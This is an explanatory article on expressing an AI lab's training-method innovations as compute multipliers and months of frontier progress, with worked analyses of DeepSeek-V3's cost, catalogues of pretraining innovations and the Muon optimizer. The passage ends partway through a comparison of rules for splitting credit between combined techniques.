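# Measuring one AI lab's innovations as multiples of training compute, and as months of progress

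## Compute multipliers, effective compute and their conversion into months

A compute multiplier measures the benefit of a better method for training an AI model as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. A method with a multiplier of 2 improves a model as much as doubling its training compute. Because the industry's use of compute grows at a fairly steady pace, researchers can also convert a multiplier into the number of months by which one developer advanced the frontier, the highest capability of any model existing at a given date. An advance of six months means that, without this developer's methods, the industry would have reached the same capability about six months later.

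People often ask Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, whether it speeds up AI progress. Former OpenAI staff founded the company on safety grounds, and critics accuse it of hastening the technology whose dangers it warns about. The forum post *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* gives a milder answer, "at least a little", because one more serious competitor pushes other companies to release their models sooner. A compute multiplier measures only the part of a lab's influence that comes from better training methods, so it leaves out this competitive pressure.

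### Training compute and the scaling curve

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). In *Training compute of frontier AI models*, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2 × 10^25, nearly 70 times as much. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have now likely passed 10^26 FLOP.

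With fixed methods, more training compute gives a more capable model. The scaling curve relates compute to capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, illustrated it in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), using dollars in place of compute: a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points, so the curve is a straight line when the horizontal axis is logarithmic. Amodei made these numbers up, but in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the estimated capabilities of real models also appear to rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

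Suppose a lab finds a method with a multiplier of 2. The 40% score now costs $5 million instead of $10 million, and the 60% score costs $50 million instead of $100 million, so the whole curve moves left. If the lab still spends $10 million, it gets what $20 million used to buy, a score of about 46% on Amodei's line.

Labs mostly use the gain to get a higher score. Amodei argues that a more capable model is worth so much that companies put any saving back into training a better one. This matters for converting the gain into months, because reproducing an existing model more cheaply doesn't advance the frontier. To do that, a lab has to use the better method in a training run large enough to surpass the best existing model.

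Amodei also counts new chips and better use of hardware as shifts of the curve, since the axis in that example is money. They do not shift it when the axis is FLOP, because a cheaper chip lowers the price of an operation without changing how many operations a model needs.

### The multiplier and effective compute

The compute multiplier, M, is how many times more training compute the old methods would need to match the new ones. Amodei thinks every frontier company regularly finds improvements with multipliers that are often about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and occasionally 10x.

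The same quantity also goes by the name "compute-equivalent gain". Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used it to compare techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. Their recipe works for any method:

1. Train a model with compute C and the old methods, in the most efficient way those methods allow, and measure its performance.
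2. Train a model with the same compute C and the new method, and measure its performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old methods would need to reach the new model's performance.
4. Divide: M = C′ / C.

The third step is difficult because labs rarely train a larger model with outdated methods just to find out how it would have done. Davidson and colleagues could often give only a lower bound. Toolformer, a small language model with access to tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times more training compute, so the tools were worth more than 20x on those tests. The choice of test can change the multiplier enormously. Training a model on human examples and preferences was worth more than 3,900x at following instructions, but gave no improvement on many standard language benchmarks. A multiplier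 for a lab's work as a whole therefore needs to be based on a broad measure of capability.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the multiplier in the opposite direction. It starts with a model trained with the old methods and compute C, and finds the least compute the new methods need to match it. If they need C / f(C), the multiplier at that scale is f(C). When the old and new curves are parallel, both definitions give the same multiplier at every scale. When the new curve is steeper or flatter, the multiplier changes with training compute, and the method is a scale-dependent innovation.

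Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute multiplier of the methods used, relative to a stated baseline. A lab that trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, using methods three times as efficient as those of 2023, has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 terms. The same run would have a far larger effective compute relative to the methods of 2019, so a figure without a baseline is of little use. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts GPT-4's effective compute at 100,000 to a million times that of GPT-2, which came out about four years earlier. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the term differently. In its economic model, effective compute is the amount of research work that a stock of chips supplies by running AI models as researchers.

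### Where the unit comes from

Computer scientists have long judged an algorithm by the resources it needs to solve a given problem. AI researchers usually reported progress as higher scores, without the resources used to reach them. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020), both then at OpenAI, applied the older approach to AI by fixing a score and measuring how the compute needed to reach it fell over the years.

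The score came from AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that set off the wave of interest in the field. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown took later image-recognition networks, mostly from public code, and trained each one until it did as well. They calculated the compute this took by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images the network had gone through. AlexNet needed 90 passes over the training images, while EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed four passes with about half the operations in each, so it took 44 times less compute in total.

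The rate of algorithmic progress, R, is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year through better methods or data. R describes the whole field, while M describes a particular method or set of methods. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute needed halves every 16 months, which gives an R of 2^(12/16), or 1.68x a year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) later found a halving about every eight months for language models, and other estimates vary widely around that. Anson Ho suspects, in an Epoch AI newsletter, that most of the gain comes from better training data, which would make the word "algorithmic" somewhat misleading.

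Hernandez and Brown also multiplied the two trends together. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency improved 25-fold, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. They imagined scaling up the models of 2012 until these matched the models of 2018, using more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, but "nothing more clever than that". They called this part of their work more speculative than the rest.

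The 44x figure depends on incidental details of the comparison. AlexNet came within a fraction of a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its makers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30x. The target accuracy was also low by later standards. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), which reports a faster doubling time of about nine months, gives the low target as one reason the 2020 method tends to underestimate progress.

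Applying the method to the frontier poses a bigger difficulty. Hernandez and Brown measured how much less compute it took to repeat an old result, whereas a frontier lab produces a result that nobody has had before. They thought the gains at the frontier were probably larger. A scaled-up version of DQN, an early game-playing system, could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute or more to play Go at the level of DeepMind's AlphaGo. Nobody is going to run that experiment, so an estimate of M at the frontier has to rest on a scaling curve for the old methods, extended beyond the largest model that anyone trained with them.

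Their data also included some single-lab cases. DeepMind's AlphaZero matched its predecessor AlphaGo Zero at Go with 8 times less compute, about a year later. OpenAI retrained its system for the video game Dota to the same skill with 5 times less compute, two months after the original, partly because the game no longer changed during training. Hernandez and Brown warned against treating these results as rates of progress for the whole field, because each came mostly from one research group over a short time.

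### From multipliers to months

Converting a multiplier into time requires compute growth, G, the factor by which the training compute of leading models rises each year. Epoch AI found that the training compute of "notable" models, such as those that were highly cited or set a record on a well-known benchmark, grew 4.1x a year between 2010 and May 2024 (90% confidence interval 3.7x to 4.6x). All the examples here use 4.1, although Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives 5x for frontier language models since 2020.

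If training compute stands at C₀ today and grows exponentially, then after t years it is

C(t) = C₀ × G^t

A lab that trains with C₀ and methods worth M gets the capability that the old methods would give at M × C₀. An industry that kept to the old methods would have that much compute when G^t = M. Taking logarithms gives t = ln M / ln G in years, so

months = 12 × ln M / ln G

With G = 4.1, the natural logarithm of G is 1.411. A 2x method therefore converts to 12 × 0.693 / 1.411, or 5.9 months, which is also how long training compute takes to double.

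| Compute multiplier (M) | Share of the old compute still needed | Months at G = 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 83% | 1.6 |
| 1.5x | 67% | 3.4 |
| 2x | 50% | 5.9 |
| 3x | 33% | 9.3 |
| 4.1x | 24% | 12.0 |
| 10x | 10% | 19.6 |

This table converts multipliers into months of compute growth, with methods held constant. In practice methods also improve, and some researchers use the combined rate of progress for the conversion. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* counts a year of overall progress as about 15x effective compute. At that rate, every multiplier converts to fewer months than in this table.

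When a lab combines methods, their compute multipliers multiply and their equivalents in months add. A lab that finds a 2x method and a 10x method has a combined multiplier of 20x, which converts to 25.5 months, the sum of 5.9 and 19.6. Four methods of 1.2x each combine to 2.07x, or 6.2 months, slightly more than a single doubling. Because the conversion is logarithmic, overestimating M by a factor of two adds 5.9 months, whether the true value is 2x or 20x.

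Adding the months works only if the methods do not reduce each other's gains. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on small language models by removing improvements one at a time and then together. Multiplying the individual gains gave 21.7x over the LSTM, an older type of network, but the measured total was 7.9x. That is 17.6 months rather than 26.2, so adding the separate figures would overstate the total gain by more than eight months.

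### One-time shifts and lasting changes in speed

The formula gives the size of a one-time shift. If a lab finds a 2x method and uses it at the frontier, the frontier is then 5.9 months ahead of where it would have been, but it advances no faster than before. The lead lasts only as long as other labs would have gone without an equivalent method. The rival lag, L, is the time until they have one, by copying or by their own discovery.

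A lasting change in speed instead produces a lead that grows over time, so a figure in months for such a change needs a date. Suppose one lab's work raised R for the whole field from 2 to 3 and kept it there. After one year the frontier would be ahead by a factor of 3/2, or 3.4 months. The lead would be 6.9 months after two years, already more than the one-time doubling gave, and 10.3 months after three.

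The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It is an industry-wide change, and does not by itself show how much of it came from better methods or from which lab. It also falls well short of a self-sustaining acceleration. Tadepalli reserves the term "software-driven intelligence explosion" for AI progress that keeps raising its own growth rate while compute and human labour stay fixed.

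A single model release isn't enough to distinguish a one-time jump from a faster rate of progress. This problem arose with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* expressed the jump in months of progress and raised the possibility that it was the start of a faster trend. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought it was too early to say, because Mythos was a single data point and an unusually large increase in training compute might explain the jump. If compute explained all of it, Anthropic would have moved further along the existing scaling curve, and the multiplier for its methods would be 1.

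## Comparing a lab's model with the industry trend: the DeepSeek-V3 calculation

Even when extra compute cannot explain a lab's result, the lab may not deserve credit for all of it. Methods improve across the industry, so a competent developer should be able to match last year's models at a lower cost. On one view, a lab earns credit only for improving efficiency faster than the industry trend. Amodei's January 2025 essay applied this standard to DeepSeek-V3, a rival lab's model.

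The rival was DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that grew out of a hedge fund. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, a model it described as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek (2024) put the cost of training it at $5.576 million. A month later the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia fell by about 17%. Amodei argued that V3 was not a unique breakthrough and that its cost was roughly what one would expect from the industry's normal progress.

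### Amodei's calculation

The calculation starts from Amodei's guess that the cost of training a model of fixed quality falls about 4x a year. That is well above Hernandez and Brown's 1.68x, partly because it includes hardware improvements and partly because Amodei thought algorithmic progress had sped up. Two 2x innovations would produce a year's decline, as would seven or eight 1.2x innovations.

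Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before the essay. With costs falling 4x a year, an equally good model should by then have cost a quarter to a third as much. Amodei also considered V3 worse than Sonnet and GPT-4o by about 2x on the scaling curve, meaning that a model as good as V3 would have cost about half as much as Sonnet even with Sonnet's methods. Multiplying 4x by 2x gives 8x, so it would have been "totally normal" for V3 to cost an eighth as much as the American models.

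Amodei gave Sonnet's cost only as "a few $10M's", but concluded that DeepSeek was at best on trend and probably below it.

The same reasoning works for any lab:

expected saving = (yearly trend)^(years elapsed) × quality gap

lab multiplier = observed saving ÷ expected saving

A lab multiplier of 1x means the lab is exactly on trend. If Sonnet cost $30 million (an assumed figure) and V3 cost $6 million, the observed saving is 5x. The trend predicted 8x, so DeepSeek's lab multiplier is 5/8, or about 0.63x. An 8x saving would have brought the cost down to $3.75 million, and DeepSeek spent 1.6 times that.

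Treating the whole 5x saving as DeepSeek's own compute multiplier would give 13.7 months of progress, whereas the corrected multiplier of 0.63x gives minus 4.0 months. The negative figure means that DeepSeek's methods trailed the trend, not that the company pushed the frontier back.

An outsider can apply the rule to a secretive lab without knowing which methods it used. The rule requires only the training costs and dates of two models, the industry trend, and a comparison of the models' quality. It also avoids crediting a lab for industry-wide progress. A developer that merely kept up with everyone else would show a 4x saving after a year, and the rule correctly gives it a multiplier of 1x.

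### How easily the result changes

With so few inputs, each of them matters a great deal. Changing only the yearly trend gives the following results:

| Yearly fall in cost | Expected saving | Lab multiplier | Months at G = 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 4x | 1.25x | +1.9 |
| 2.5x | 5x | 1.0x | 0 |
| 4x | 8x | 0.63x | −4.0 |
| 10x | 20x | 0.25x | −11.8 |

DeepSeek is ahead of the industry if costs fall by less than 2.5x a year, and behind it if they fall faster. Published estimates of the trend are both above and below 2.5x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, includes an example where costs fell by about 2.5x a year, although for a single small and old model. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and seven years later a small open project called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73.

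The post's author also suspects that Amodei's 4x contains double-counting. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their peak speed. It buys more chips, and because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, they run at only 40%. Engineers then bring them back to 60%. They might record a 1.5x improvement, but an operation costs no less than it did before the purchase. If gains like this make up part of the 4x, the expected saving is too high and the rule understates DeepSeek's innovation. The author admits to having no experience training language models and presents this as a guess about what Amodei meant.

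The result depends just as much on Sonnet's cost. With the trend back at 4x, a cost of $20 million would lower DeepSeek's multiplier to 0.42x, while $50 million would raise it to 1.04x. Both costs could be described as "a few" tens of millions.

The 2x quality gap is Amodei's own judgement. If V3 had been as good as Sonnet, the expected saving would have been 4x and DeepSeek's multiplier 1.25x. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was ahead in mathematics and competitive programming, slightly behind Sonnet on engineering tasks, and behind both American models in factual knowledge in English. Amodei wrote that Sonnet remained much better at real-world coding and called the 2x gap "quite generous" to V3. He also acknowledged that a position on a scaling curve is a crude average over different strengths. A broad capability index would make the comparison depend less on one person's judgement, but someone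 would still have to choose its tests.

### Cost and compute

Amodei's calculation is in dollars, whereas a compute multiplier is based on operations. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) separates the trends in algorithms and hardware. For algorithms, it uses the eight-month halving time, which is equivalent to 2.8x a year. Better hardware doubles performance for the same money every two years, or 1.4x a year. Multiplied together, these rates give 4x a year, the same as Amodei's guess, but only the 2.8x comes from better methods.

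To repeat the calculation in FLOP, we need V3's training compute. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the standard approximation of six operations per active parameter per token, training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In its list of the largest models, Epoch AI estimates 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 11 times as much. With the same 2x quality gap and a year of progress at 2.8x, the expected saving is 5.7x. Dividing 11 by 5.7 now gives DeepSeek a multiplier of 1.9x, well ahead of the trend.

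On these figures, DeepSeek used 11 times fewer operations but spent only 5 times less money, so each operation cost it about twice as much. That is possible, because Epoch AI calculates in a newsletter on R1 that DeepSeek's chips ran at only about 23% of their peak speed. The parts of a mixture-of-experts model sit on many different chips, and sending data between them takes time. Epoch AI thinks the real mystery is why V3 cost so much.

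But the compute figure for Sonnet is uncertain. Anthropic has not published it, so Epoch AI inferred it from Sonnet's benchmark scores, using the relation between compute and scores in other models. That is circular here, because if Anthropic's methods were unusually efficient, Sonnet would have scored like a model with more compute, and the estimate would be too high. This problem appeared when Epoch AI checked the method on models with known compute. DeepSeek-V2, V3's predecessor, scored like a model with 4.6 times its actual compute. The average error across the checks was a factor of 2.2. If Sonnet's true compute was lower than the estimate by that factor, DeepSeek's multiplier falls to 0.88x and the company is behind the trend again.

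The comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is firmer because Meta published the details needed to calculate the model's training compute. Llama took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 11 times as much as V3, and came out only five months earlier. According to another Epoch AI newsletter, on spending, V3 performed as well or better, so the comparison needs no adjustment for quality. The same newsletter gives the trend as about 3x a year for the main phase of training. Dividing the compute ratio by a full year of progress at that rate would still leave DeepSeek with a multiplier of 3.8x.

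The newsletter nevertheless says that V3's improvement over earlier approaches "should not be viewed as highly unusual". This is hard to reconcile with its own trend of 3x a year, at which an elevenfold saving would take more than two years. Most likely, Llama was already behind. The newsletter on R1 notes that Llama 3 70B, a smaller model from the same family, lacked many of V3's architectural innovations. The 3.8x therefore measures DeepSeek's lead over Meta, and most of it disappears if V3 is compared with models from the most efficient labs. Using the rule well requires a reference model near the frontier of efficiency, but the labs that make such models rarely publish their compute.

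### Whether other analysts agreed

Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and wrote the essay to defend American export controls on chips, so he had a motive to play V3 down. But anyone can rerun his calculation with other numbers. He also calls V3 "the real innovation", credits DeepSeek's engineers with impressive work on memory use and mixture of experts, and accepts the company's reported cost.

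That cost has held up fairly well. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used ordinary scaling formulas to predict about 2.5 million hours for such a model and concluded that DeepSeek had not evaded known scaling laws. This check supports the amount of computing but does not measure how good the resulting model should be.

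The $5.576 million figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* estimates that experiments for the main training phase took another two to four times the reported compute. This omission is serious for an assessment of DeepSeek's finances, but it matters little for a compute multiplier if the figure for the other model also covers only the final training run.

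RAND agrees with Amodei that DeepSeek's gains follow predictable industry trends, though its commentary also argues for export controls. The Epoch AI newsletter on R1, which does not argue for them, gives a best guess that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American labs in software efficiency. At 3x a year, six months is a factor of 1.7, which would give DeepSeek a multiplier of 0.58x relative to those labs. That is close to the 0.63x from the assumed costs, although the newsletter reached its estimate by comparing V3 with other labs' models in general.

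Interconnects judges V3 more favourably, calling it extremely good for the number of operations used, compared with similar models and probably even with some closed ones. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, take a position in between. They consider falling costs normal and don't find it very surprising that DeepSeek matched GPT-4o seven months after its release, but they stress that DeepSeek reached this combination of cost and capability first. A statistical comparison by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, also favours DeepSeek, though against weaker competition. They estimate that the company uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers do.

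These analysts disagree less than they appear to, because they compare DeepSeek with different groups of models. V3 was clearly more efficient than the best open models of 2024. It is uncertain whether V3 was also more efficient than the best closed models, and Epoch AI's estimate makes this somewhat less likely.

Some of the saving may not have been DeepSeek's own work. Patel and colleagues think that part of its training data came from OpenAI's models. Interconnects notes that this is hard to prove because so much of ChatGPT's output is now on the web. Amodei took no position on these reports. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively estimates that training on a stronger model's output can reduce the compute needed by a factor of several. If such data had contributed even a factor of 1.5, the saving from DeepSeek's own methods would fall from 5x to 3.3x, and its multiplier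 from 0.63x to 0.42x.

### Labs that sustain the trend

The rule can understate a lab's contribution because the industry trend includes that lab's own work. Suppose four labs each find methods worth 1.41x a year and share them all. Together they improve by 1.41^4, or 4x a year. Every lab is then exactly on trend, so the rule gives each one a multiplier of 1x and zero months of progress. But if one lab closed and nobody replaced its work, the trend would drop to 2.8x a year, and each year without it would set the frontier back by another 2.9 months.

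One defense of the zero is that somebody else would have done the work. Amodei takes roughly this view of DeepSeek, expecting American companies to reach similar costs soon, "because they too are achieving the usual trend". If that is right, V3 made little difference to the pace of progress. Patel and colleagues expected Western labs to copy DeepSeek's published improvements almost immediately. If they do, DeepSeek's work becomes part of the trend, and later comparisons count it as general progress. Interconnects reports that the team behind OLMo, an open model from the research institute Ai2, was already taking direct inspiration from DeepSeek's methods.

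Leaving a lab's own models out when estimating the trend only partly solves this, because the trend still includes models from other labs that copied its methods. Solving it fully would require knowing which methods were new, and outsiders often can't tell. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that DeepSeek made genuine breakthroughs but in some cases used innovations that American companies already knew. One of these may be training with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and are faster to compute with than the usual 16-bit ones. DeepSeek says it was the first to validate such training on an extremely large model, but according to Patel and colleagues, leading American labs had been doing it for some time.

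## Adding up the techniques a lab invented

A more direct approach is to list the techniques a lab invented, measure each by training one model with it and another without it, and multiply the results. Unlike Amodei's rule, this approach credits a lab for sustaining the industry trend. In the example of four equally productive labs, each would get 1.41x and 2.9 months a year instead of zero.

The approach needs a complete list of techniques, the inventor and multiplier for each, and a fair way to combine the multipliers when techniques from several labs work together.

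### Lists of innovations

Researchers' existing lists of innovations do not include compute multipliers. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) took innovations from a survey of large language models and checked which ones the ten largest publicly documented models had adopted. Of the 26 innovations that came from industry and had at least one adopter, Google (excluding DeepMind) had originated 14, OpenAI five and Meta three. The ten models had adopted Google's innovations 55 times, OpenAI's 19 times and Meta's 13 times.

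Cottier and colleagues credited each innovation to the earliest relevant publication that introduced it, which was often hard to identify. For pre-normalization, which rescales the numbers going into each layer of a network, they credited one paper. The makers of the large model Megatron-LM cited two others, one of which cited a computer vision paper as its inspiration. Cottier and colleagues left out weight decay, a standard method for keeping a network's weights small, because its origin could go back to a statistical technique from 1943. Removing one debatable entry, the use of examples in a prompt to show a model what to do, would have moved Meta ahead of OpenAI in the ranking.

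Counting innovations also treats them all as equally valuable. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated efficiency gains to the 2025 frontier and attributed 91% of them to two changes, Google's Transformer and DeepMind's "Chinchilla" rule for balancing model size against training data. They are quoted in a forum linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI.

Barnett (2025) compiled a newer list in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* to find out whether limits on computing would slow algorithmic progress. It contains 36 innovations in pretraining, the main phase of training, that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. Barnett chose these models because they were among the best open models when released and their developers had described the training in detail. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments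 and recorded the speed of the hardware.

Most of the innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments in the Transformer paper used 4 × 10^19 FLOP, several thousand times less than training GPT-3, and ran on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. About half could have been developed under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, or under a cap of eight Nvidia H100 chips. But among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the total grew 2.53x a year (95% confidence interval 1.86x to 3.38x). These figures exclude unpublished failed experiments and later work to confirm that a technique still helps in larger models.

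Barnett's table gives the sector and country behind each innovation, but not the employer. Industry produced 29 of the 36 and universities seven. The United States was a source of 24, and China of six. Barnett gives a figure for one company, DeepSeek, which developed five of the 17 innovations catalogued for V3. That share may be too high, because developers are more likely to cite their own work.

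Two of DeepSeek's five techniques also build on other people's ideas, which have their own entries in the table. One is a test of "fill-in-the-middle" training, in which a model learns to fill a gap in a text. The other is DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several tokens at once, an idea other researchers had published almost eight months earlier. A lab's total therefore depends on how much credit it gets for refining or confirming a technique.

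Barnett suggests that future work estimate a compute multiplier for each innovation. For 13 of the 36, the multiplier would be about 1x, because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently, for example by dividing it among many chips. They save time, memory and money without much reducing the number of operations. Some are still essential for training frontier models, which are far too large for one chip. The catalogue also has only four entries for data and tokenization (the splitting of text into tokens). If Anson Ho is right that better data explains most of the industry's gains, a list of named inventions will miss much of what makes one lab more efficient than another.

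### Measuring one technique: Muon

The Muon optimizer shows how hard it is to measure even a published technique. An optimizer is the part of the training software that adjusts a model's weights. After each batch of training data, the software calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. The optimizer turns the gradient into an update. AdamW, long the standard choice, scales the update for each weight separately. Muon instead treats all the weights in a layer as a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers, and works in three steps:

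1. Add the new gradient to a running total of earlier ones: M_t = μM_(t−1) + gradient. The constant μ, usually 0.95, makes older gradients count for less. (M here is a matrix, not a compute multiplier.)
2. Orthogonalise the total. Any matrix can be written as UΣV^T, where Σ holds the strengths of the different directions in which it acts. Muon replaces M_t with approximately UV^T, which gives all those directions equal strength.
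3. Subtract the result, multiplied by a learning rate, from the weights.

The second step keeps a few directions from dominating the learning. It takes some extra computation, which Muon limits with a quick approximation.

*Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Muon optimizer and reported that it made learning from the same data over 30% more efficient. The optimizer drew on earlier work, including a 2018 optimizer called Shampoo. According to PyTorch, the project behind a popular AI software library, Muon increased training speed by 35% in a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

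The Chinese company Moonshot AI then adapted Muon for large models. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, found that the original version lost its advantage as they trained larger models on more data, because some weights kept growing. They added weight decay, which AdamW already had, and adjusted the size of each update to the shape of its matrix. They trained five pairs of models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted a scaling curve for each optimizer. Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's training compute, a multiplier of 1.92x. A second study, *Muon: Training and Trade-offs with Latent Attention and MoE* (2025), also found that Muon needed 48–52% of AdamW's compute.

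Other researchers measured smaller gains from Muon. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared eleven optimizers after tuning each one's settings separately. Muon's advantage over AdamW fell from 1.4x at about 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1x at 1.2 billion, where Muon no longer improved average benchmark scores. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, trained models of similar sizes and found a steady gain of about 1.4x. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) puts the gain at 1.55x (confidence interval 1.49x to 1.63x).

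| Comparison | Parameters | Muon's multiplier | Months at G = 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.4–1.5 billion | 1.92x (1/0.52) | 5.6 |
| Wen and colleagues, smallest model | 0.1 billion | 1.4x | 2.9 |
| Wen and colleagues, largest model | 1.2 billion | 1.1x | 0.8 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 0.19–1.4 billion | 1.4x | 2.9 |
| *Improving Neural Network Training* | up to 6.7 billion (0.8 billion active) | 1.55x | 3.7 |

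One reason for the disagreement is the quality of the baseline. Wen and colleagues made a widely copied AdamW training recipe as much as twice as fast by changing only its learning rate. A new optimizer that appears twice as fast as that recipe may therefore be no faster than a well-tuned AdamW. Liu and colleagues did search for good AdamW settings, so this criticism applies less clearly to their result.

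Muon's gain also depends on its settings. Researchers usually tune a small model and use a formula to choose the settings for larger ones, where repeated tuning would take too much compute. When Qiu and colleagues scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, its gain at 1.4 billion parameters fell from about 1.4x to below 1.1x. They suspect that poorly chosen settings explain most of the conflict between earlier studies. They also point out that a 2% difference in a model's loss (its error in predicting text) can change the estimated compute by 40%, because loss falls so slowly as compute increases.

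Wen and colleagues extrapolated from their results that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Later evidence suggests that Muon remains useful in large models. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon matched or beat AdamW in mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, and did especially well when each update used a large batch of data. PyTorch lists Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu AI's 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 among the models trained with Muon or a variant. Adoption suggests that the developers expected a benefit, but we can't work out the multiplier from it.

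The result also depends on whether one compares optimizers by data or by training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won every comparison on equal amounts of data, but AdamW did better on language models given equal training time. In the basic version tested, Muon's calculations took up more than half of the training time. Liu and colleagues, using a version built for large clusters, put the delay from the optimizer at only 1–3%.

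Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular uses, can even reverse the ranking. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that, with enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than models pretrained with Muon. The reversal came at a lower ratio of data to parameters in larger models. A multiplier based on pretraining loss could therefore overstate what Muon contributes to a finished product.

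For pretraining alone, about 1.4x or 1.5x seems a reasonable estimate, with 2x towards the top of the range. That uncertainty would be tolerable for one technique, but it accumulates over a list. Five techniques worth 1.1x each give a lab 4 months of progress, while five worth 1.92x each give it 28 months. If researchers tend to compare their inventions with weak baselines, the errors will mostly be overestimates and will not cancel out.

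### Techniques that work better together

Even a precise multiplier for Muon would not settle who should get credit for it. Jordan and colleagues invented the optimizer, but their version lost much of its advantage in larger training runs. Moonshot fixed this partly with weight decay, an old technique already used in the AdamW baseline. *Dion3* (2026) adds that Moonshot's success also relied on software that happened to store data in a way that suited Muon, and on a mixture-of-experts design that kept most matrices small enough to process with little compute. Some of the credit might then belong to the people who developed that software and design.

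A simple example shows the problem. Suppose lab A's method gives 2x on its own and lab B's gives 1.5x, but the two together give 4x. There are at least three ways to assign credit:

| Rule | Lab A | Lab B | Product | Months for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each method on its own | 2x | 1.5x | 3x | 5.9 + 3.4 = 9.3 |
| Each method as the last one added | 2.67x | 2x | 5.33x | 8.3 + 5.9 = 14.2 |
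| Shapley value | 2.31x | 1.73x | 4x | 7.1 + 4.7 = 11.8 |

If method A alone is worth 2x training compute, method B alone 1.5x, and both together 4x, multiplying the separate gains gives only 3x, which misses the extra gain from combining them. Measuring each method as the last one added counts that extra gain twice. A then gets 4/1.5, or 2.67x, and B gets 4/2, or 2x, so the product is 5.33x.

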